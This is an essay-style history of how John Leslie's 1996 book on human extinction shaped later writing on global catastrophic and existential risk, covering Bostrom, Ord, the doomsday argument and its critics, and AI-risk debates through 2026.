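In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which 25 authors discussed many of the topics that Leslie had covered alone. In their *Introduction*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. According to Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, the threshold was roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Ten million people were about 0.15 percent of the world's population at the time, so the definition includes wars and plagues of a kind that humanity has already survived. The new term widened the subject from human extinction,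 Leslie's concern, to include smaller disasters, much as Bostrom's "existential risk" had widened it to include permanent stagnation. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the term still lacks "a single crisp definition".

Specialists now wrote about dangers that Leslie had surveyed as a philosopher, and some were less worried than he had been. According to Baum's summary of the 22 chapters, the one on climate change considered a global catastrophe unlikely any time soon and called prevailing alarmism unhelpful. Another argued that high-energy physics experiments pose no credible risk. The book warned that artificial intelligence might destroy us, but also suggested that a "Friendly" AI might protect us from every other danger. It added a chapter on totalitarian government, which Leslie had not listed separately. No chapter was devoted to the moral question Leslie had asked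 in "Why Prolong Human History?", although Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue that society should spend much more on reducing these risks.

Baum listed *The End of the World* first among five earlier works on the subject. The list is chronological, so the book's position shows that he regarded it as the earliest of the recent literature, not necessarily the most important. He noted that each work had a single author, and thought that global catastrophic risk was now emerging as a field of its own.

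Ćirković's chapter 6, *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008), includes a section on the doomsday argument within a wider discussion of how our own survival distorts the record of past disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening and leaves observers in only one in ten of the worlds where it happens. Out of 100 worlds, 50 escape the catastrophe and 5 still have observers after it. Only 5 of the 55 worlds with observers, or about 9 percent, have the catastrophe in their past. People who estimated the danger from their own history would put it far too low.

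This reasoning also raises estimates of risk, but unlike the doomsday argument, it does not depend on anyone's birth rank. The chapter's abstract credits Bostrom with laying the foundations of a detailed theory of selection effects and does not mention Carter or Leslie. The doomsday argument had become one application of that theory, alongside Bostrom's simulation argument and the puzzle of why we see no extraterrestrials.

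Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the same reasoning to extinction risks in *Anthropic Shadow*. Their references begin with *The End of the World*, followed by several other general books on catastrophes, which suggests that they too used Leslie's book mainly as a survey of dangers.

The doomsday argument was still unresolved. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a 2008 article for the journal *Think*, Bostrom wrote that philosophers had found "no simple or trivial flaw" in it despite intense scrutiny. Leslie was still using it in 2010, when he suggested that if humans spread across the galaxy, perhaps only one in 100,000 of them would have lived as early as we do.

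### "The Precipice"

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, gave Leslie the clearest credit of this period. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) described how fear of human extinction grew after Hiroshima through the work of Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein, the writer Jonathan Schell, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Because nuclear war was the dominant danger, philosophers discussed the new moral questions as "nuclear ethics", and the conversation faded when the Cold War ended.

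In chapter 2 of *The Precipice*, Ord traces modern thinking about existential risk to Leslie's *The End of the World*, which broadened the discussion from nuclear war to human extinction. Ord writes that Bostrom read the book and built on it by identifying and analysing a wider range of existential risks, which are the subject of *The Precipice*. Ord credited the term "existential risk" to Bostrom's 2002 paper, according to the University of Oxford's *We're all playing Russian roulette*.

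Ord's history is brief, but Bostrom's footnotes support it. Ord credits Leslie with widening the range of dangers considered and leaves out the doomsday argument and Leslie's case against Rawls.

Ord followed Bostrom in treating other outcomes besides extinction as existential catastrophes. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. He included in "humanity" any moral agents that humans might create in future, whereas Leslie had doubted that even a very clever machine would be one of us.

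In 2021, The New York Review of Books published a review by Jim Holt that explains how Ord reached his estimates for the next hundred years. In a footnote, Holt called Leslie's book "the first analytical survey" of the full range of ways humanity could die out. Ord's figures show how far opinion about the main dangers had moved since Leslie's book.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Leslie's concern in the 1990s |
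|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | People might choose to let machines replace them |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Gene splicing could produce new diseases for use as weapons |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | The Soviet collapse might have made accidental war more likely |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Methane could cause runaway warming |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | A new disease could kill humans as myxomatosis killed rabbits |

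Ord gave nuclear war and climate change low probabilities because he asked whether they could kill everyone or make recovery impossible. He estimated that the explosions and fires of a full-scale nuclear war would kill about 250 million people. A nuclear winter could kill many more, but he expected New Zealand, at least, to survive with most of its technology intact. He also thought human activity probably could not set off runaway warming. Leslie had faced the same difficulty, that people in remote places might survive a nuclear war, and answered it partly by pointing to ozone loss. Schell had similarly feared that nuclear war would destroy the ozone layer, but Holt writes that the theory behind this fear "has not held up".

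Ord estimated the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, mainly because humans have already survived some 3,000 centuries. This inference from survival is open to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described. The inference is safest for asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts because, as they noted, astronomers can measure the frequency of these events directly.

The greatest change is in artificial intelligence. By Holt's reconstruction, Ord assumed a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within the century, and about a one in five chance that the result would be catastrophic if it did. Like Bostrom in 2002, Ord worried that powerful machines would pursue goals their makers had failed to specify properly. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned" covers, so it is hard to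 tell whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes Leslie's scenario, in which people deliberately hand over the world to machines.

After adding other dangers, including technologies that nobody has yet foreseen, Ord arrived at a total risk of about 1 in 6. He based this estimate on the dangers alone, without using the doomsday argument. He shared Leslie's belief that the present is unusually dangerous, and named the period "the Precipice". Mogensen finds the same belief in Leslie and in Sagan, who called our era "the time of perils". Ord has credited Sagan in particular for his own version.

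### Ord's moral case

Leslie had to argue at length against philosophers who thought that people who never exist lose nothing. Ord tried to make his case for protecting humanity depend less on the outcome of that dispute. *Ethics of existential risk* lists his five grounds: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and our possible cosmic significance.

Of the reasons to protect humanity, the loss of its future moved Ord most. In chapter 2 of "The Precipice" he used Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. The second is far worse because it also destroys everything the survivors and their descendants could have done. But someone who cares nothing about possible people still has reason to prevent the deaths of the seven billion alive. Ord also argued that we have duties to earlier generations, whose unfinished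 work we inherited, and that if humans are the only moral agents in the universe, nobody else could take over from us.

He did reply to the view that it doesn't matter whether future people come into existence. He thought it implausible, but his more useful point was that nearly every version of it still gives us reason to protect future people from a permanent collapse. Almost anything that could cause extinction could also cause such a collapse, so the two sides should support many of the same precautions. He answered people who expect the future to contain more harm than good by saying that our descendants will be better placed to judge, and that we should leave them the choice. Those of Leslie's opponents who wanted no human population at all could accept that answer only if they were unsure of their view.

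Holt objected that Ord had not said how much the present should sacrifice. If each century is worth V and the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to last about six centuries, worth 6V. Halving the risk raises this to 12V, and reducing it to the natural level of 1 in 10,000 raises it to 10,000V. Each success makes the future more valuable and so seems to justify further sacrifice, until people are giving up everything for descendants who may never exist. This is a problem for any theory that counts only the value of future lives, and Leslie's utilitarianism may be more exposed to it than Ord's mixture of reasons. Ord's actual proposals were cheap, and he suggested that the world begin by spending more on protecting its future than it spends on ice cream.

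### What happened to the 70 percent

Leslie had called humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Later writers presented this estimate as a warning. In an essay for the magazine *Global Agenda*, Bostrom reported it as a risk that "exceeds 30%". Phil Torres, who now writes as Émile P. Torres, said in the textbook *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* that Leslie argued for a 30 percent chance of extinction. Both conversions are reasonable, since at most a 70 percent chance of survival implies at least a 30 percent risk, but they omit Leslie's "perhaps" and the fact that he found the number encouraging.

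Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 5 percent before he applied the doomsday argument, which raised his estimate to 30 percent. Anyone who rejects that argument, as Bostrom did, has little reason to treat the 30 percent figure as evidence of how dangerous the world is.

Leslie's 70 percent chance of surviving five centuries can be compared with single-century estimates by converting it to a constant risk of about 7 percent per century, because 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.7. His original 5 percent risk becomes about 1 percent per century. But Leslie expected most of the danger in the first century and a half. If the whole 30 percent fell within those 150 years at a constant rate, the risk in the first century would be about 21 percent. The best-known estimates also differ in what they measure.

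| Author | Outcome | Period | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | Human extinction | Five centuries | Perhaps 30% |
| Bostrom (2002) | Any existential disaster | No limit | At least 25% |
| Rees (2003) | The end of our present civilisation | The 21st century | At least 50% |
| Ord (2020) | Any existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 17% |

Ord's figure of 17 percent lies between 7 and 21 percent, but this does not mean that he and Leslie agreed, because Ord also counted permanent collapse and dystopia. His figure is compatible with Rees's 50 percent for a collapse, because Ord counted only catastrophes with no recovery. He thought that civilisation could probably recover from a collapse, since separate peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times and survivors would inherit crops, livestock and useful ruins.

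It is also unclear whether any of these numbers deserve much trust. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates and judged each method by its rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers, and usefulness of results. Doomsday-type arguments scored "very low" on everything except ease of use. One reason may be that their results vary so widely. Gott's version gives a less than 2.5 percent chance of extinction within 5,100 years, while another gives a 20 percent chance within a century.

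Individual opinions scored slightly better, with "low to medium" for rigour but "very low" for handling uncertainty. Beard and colleagues put Rees's estimate among opinions given without clear reasoning, and complained that experts often hedge a precise number with vague words instead of stating how uncertain they are. Leslie's "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" is open to the same complaint. His figure also combines an individual opinion with a doomsday argument, two of the methods Beard and colleagues rated lowest.

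Beard and colleagues accepted that the doomsday argument might help people choose a prior, to be updated with evidence about particular dangers, and wrote that Leslie had used it this way. Leslie actually started with the evidence about particular dangers and then applied the doomsday argument. The order makes no difference under Bayes's rule if all the probabilities are known, but Leslie had to guess both his initial estimate and how much to adjust it.

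Ord's estimates are personal judgements too, but he divided the total risk among separate dangers, which makes it easier for readers to see where they disagree. He wrote that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others could improve on his numbers, and he has since revised his view of several dangers. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had increased the risk of nuclear war.

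Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to make more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. At the time, nobody had used the technique to quantify existential risk.

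## 2020 to 2026: how historians place Leslie and who still uses the doomsday argument

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres (2024) name Leslie and Rees as the most notable contributors to the field's foundation, but they date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which appeared after Leslie's book. They divide its later history into three overlapping "waves". Researchers in the first wave were transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from their biological limits. The second wave grew out of effective altruism, and researchers in the third study how weaknesses in global systems combine.

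Beard and Torres start with Bostrom partly because, in their view, earlier writers tended to focus on specific threats while Bostrom approached the subject "in a holistic way". Their description of earlier writers fits the Cold War scientists who wrote about nuclear weapons or pesticides much better than it fits Leslie. In *The End of the World*, Leslie covered well over a dozen dangers, from ozone loss to the opinions of philosophers, left room for unknown ones, and gave a single figure for the total risk. He also included dangers that Bostrom later dropped, such as supernovae.

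Their other reason is sounder: Bostrom counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and Leslie had no such category.

Beard and Torres also find that Leslie and Bostrom shared a method, the "etiological approach", which sorts risks by their main cause. Researchers trace the steps from a trigger to a catastrophe, for example from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and famine, and then look for a step they can interrupt. This works well if a disaster can happen in only a few ways. Researchers in the third wave think that many disasters are more complex than that, so they also study how exposed and vulnerable people are. The label fits Leslie's catalogue, but it fits Bostrom's work less well because his categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers sort disasters by outcome.

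### Earlier starting points

The idea of human extinction is much older than existential risk studies, so Leslie comes late in its history. Beard and Torres explain that scientists largely rejected the idea that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons, and that Darwin then made humans part of the same natural order. Mary Shelley published the novel *The Last Man* in 1826. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020) and Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) are book-length histories of the idea.

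Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace the "true foundation" of the subject to scientists and philosophers of the 1940s. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* within months of Hiroshima, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide. These people did far more than Leslie to build institutions and influence governments, but most worked on one danger at a time. Ord credits Leslie with widening the discussion beyond nuclear war.

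Isaac Asimov's claim to that credit is harder to dismiss. Beard and Bronson describe his *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first book-length work of non-fiction to classify and explore the entire range of possible existential catastrophes. If they are right, Leslie's publisher was wrong to advertise his book 17 years later as "the first comprehensive survey". Holt's more careful phrase, "the first analytical survey", could still be accurate, since five of Leslie's seven chapters deal with probability and ethics.

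### Was Leslie a techno-utopian?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, are much more critical of the field's origins. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated it since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (which can require people to choose whatever is best for the far future). They object that few people hold these views. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp also complain that Bostrom's definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without much new technology.

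Transhumanism has little to do with Leslie. He hoped that humans would colonise the galaxy, but his case for preventing extinction didn't depend on it, and he counted the replacement of people by machines among the threats. Bostrom held nearly the opposite view. Cremer and Kemp quote him as saying that permanently losing the chance to transform human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe, and point out that such a transformation could mean the end of *Homo sapiens*.

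Leslie is more open to criticism on utilitarianism. He thought additional lives worth living make the world better. Many philosophers, including some utilitarians, disagree. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson, who was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". But Leslie's view is much older than transhumanist plans for digital minds. Beard and Torres trace it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that from a utilitarian point of view extinction would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

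Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of whether that would be bad. Leslie covered both in one book, partly because he thought that people who saw nothing wrong with extinction were themselves a danger. Readers can still use his chapters on the dangers without accepting his ethics.

### Mogensen's argument from importance

Beard and Torres call Leslie's defence of the doomsday argument the most detailed to date. They write that researchers in the field widely accept this kind of reasoning, while outsiders tend to be sceptical. That seems to overstate support for the doomsday argument itself. Bostrom rejected it, Ord did without it, and Beard's own 2020 review of methods rated such arguments very low. Beard and Torres say that the second wave preferred evidence, even very limited evidence, partly because of the influence of Bayesian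 probability. Leslie's argument itself applies Bayes's rule, so the objection was presumably to how much he inferred from a single fact.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks that Leslie's argument fails but that a closely related one works. Like Leslie, he believes that we live in a period of great danger and that humanity will probably last a very long time if it survives. If so, people alive now are unusually important, because they can affect whether that long future happens. Mogensen measures a person's importance by how much the most consequential action open to them, for better or worse, could be expected to change the total value of human history, whether or not they take that action.

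Suppose that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period and that nobody else is as important as they are. If humanity dies out in that period, after 100 billion births, they will make up 10 percent of everyone who ever lived. If it survives and reaches 100 trillion births, they will make up 0.01 percent. Under the self-sampling assumption, you are 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if humanity dies out soon. A prior probability of 5 percent for early extinction therefore rises to about 98 percent, the same as it did with birth rank.

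Olum and others had used the self-indication assumption to cancel the shift that birth rank causes. Mogensen agrees that birth rank should make no difference, but argues that importance should. Before you think about your birth rank, you already know that you are "here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether human history is short or long. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be that person if there are 1,000 times fewer people. This favours a short history by the same factor as the self-indication assumption favours a long one, so the two cancel.

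You then learn nothing new from your birth rank. If you are here now, you were obviously born before anyone who will exist only if history is long. Mogensen compares this to a witness who reports that a mugger wore a blue jumper. Once you know the witness reported this, you learn nothing more from hearing that the witness reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant.

He thinks importance is different because knowing that you are here now doesn't tell you how important you are, so your importance is new evidence. You have already used the self-indication assumption to cancel the evidence of your location, and using the assumption again would be double counting.

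An obvious objection is that we think we are important only because we know when we live, so Mogensen may himself be counting the same fact twice. He answers that knowing "I am here now" is different from knowing "I exist on Earth during the time of perils", even if both describe the same place and time. Anyone who finds this distinction too fine to justify a move from 5 percent to 98 percent will reject his argument along with Leslie's.

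Mogensen is less troubled than Bostrom by the choice of reference class. He argues that all reasoning from frequencies requires such a choice, so the problem is no special reason to reject the doomsday argument.

Mogensen suggests that we can avoid the conclusion that we are doomed by becoming much less confident in our ability to affect the long-run future. If we can't affect it, we are not especially important, and the argument loses its starting premise. We could also suppose that the danger will never fall, which would make our own period less unusual, but if the risk stayed at 15 percent per century, humanity would have a better than even chance of dying out within 450 years. Leslie could hardly have accepted Mogensen's solution, since he hoped that his book would persuade people to reduce the risk.

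### The "new study" of June 2026

In June 2026, news sites reported that researchers had calculated a date for human extinction. The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) described a "recent yet controversial breakthrough" that gave humanity a 95 percent chance of dying out within 17,100 years. There seems to have been no new study. The same numbers appear in Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, a newsletter column that explains the doomsday argument and cites no new research. Noticias Ambientales' *Mathematical model suggests survival limit for humanity* also refers to an article in Scientific American.

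About 117 billion people have been born so far. If your place in the line of all humans who will ever live is random, there is a 95 percent chance that you are not in the first 5 percent. If you are not, 117 billion is more than 5 percent of the total, so the total is less than 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion. That leaves at most about 2.22 trillion births, which would take about 17,100 years at the current rate of 130 million a year.

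This is closer to Gott's argument than to Leslie's, because it uses no evidence about bombs or germs. The answer also depends heavily on the estimate of how many people have already lived. Gizmodo attributes to Leslie an older version that starts from 70 billion births and arrives at about 10,000 years, though this version doesn't use his method. Raising the number of past births to 117 billion adds 7,000 years to the estimate, even though the risks are the same.

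The 17,100 years is an upper limit, and most of the probability falls much earlier. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* applies the same reasoning to the middle half of the line and finds a 50 percent chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now. Over the next 500 years, the period Leslie considered, total births would rise from 117 billion to 182 billion, so the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − 117/182, or about 36 percent. This is close to Leslie's 30 percent only by coincidence.

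Gott's method has worked well in other cases. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old, and estimated a 50 percent chance that it would fall between 2.67 and 24 years later. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 he predicted when 44 New York stage shows would close. By the time he published a book in 2001, 37 had closed, all within his limits. These results support the method for someone who arrives at a random moment in the life of a wall or a show, but they don't establish whether a person's birth rank is random, which Greenberg disputed.

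The newsletter column mentions the objection that the people considering the doomsday argument are not a random sample, because people thought of it as soon as they knew enough, which would be early in a long history. But counting only people who know the argument may strengthen it. In a long history, most of them will live after us, and we would be even more unusual among them than among humans in general. Bostrom's example of people who know about Crick and Watson works the same way.

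The other article lists the complaint that asteroids and nuclear wars can end the world but a birth rank can't. Leslie had an answer, since he used birth rank only to adjust an estimate based on real dangers. The forum post *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* responds to the objection that the argument would have failed in the past. In 2000 BC, after about 25 billion births, a Mesopotamian farmer could have calculated an even chance that humanity would end by about 219 BC. The post defends this as a reasonable estimate for the time, much as Leslie defended the reasoning of his ancient Roman.

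### Assessments based on particular dangers

In his 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what could kill everyone and how likely that is, which is almost exactly Leslie's question. He examined the dangers one by one and did not mention the doomsday argument. His references include Rees, Bostrom and Ord, but not Leslie or Carter.

Ó hÉigeartaigh still discusses much of Leslie's list, including strangelets, methane from thawing ground and pollutants that may reduce fertility, though he thinks it premature to treat those pollutants as an extinction threat. He considers extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely. One estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, puts the chance below 1 in 870,000 per year. By another estimate, a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, but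 it would probably not kill everyone directly. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a combination of disasters is more dangerous, because a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid.

For new technologies, Ó hÉigeartaigh had to rely largely on expert opinion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. He wrote that no other species' extinction is a close guide to ours, so researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

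By the autumn of 2026, public debate centred on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people first learned in September, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic published a resignation post, that AI researchers often put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers set out to examine the arguments as a newcomer. He began with whether an AI can want anything, and drew on a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky and a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone.

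Gowers noted that in some circles it is not considered extreme to put the chance of AI killing everyone within five years at 30 percent. Leslie's 30 percent estimate covered five centuries and every danger he could think of. Gowers also calculated that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average. This figure counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on Leslie's disputed claim that we have a duty to bring future generations into existence.
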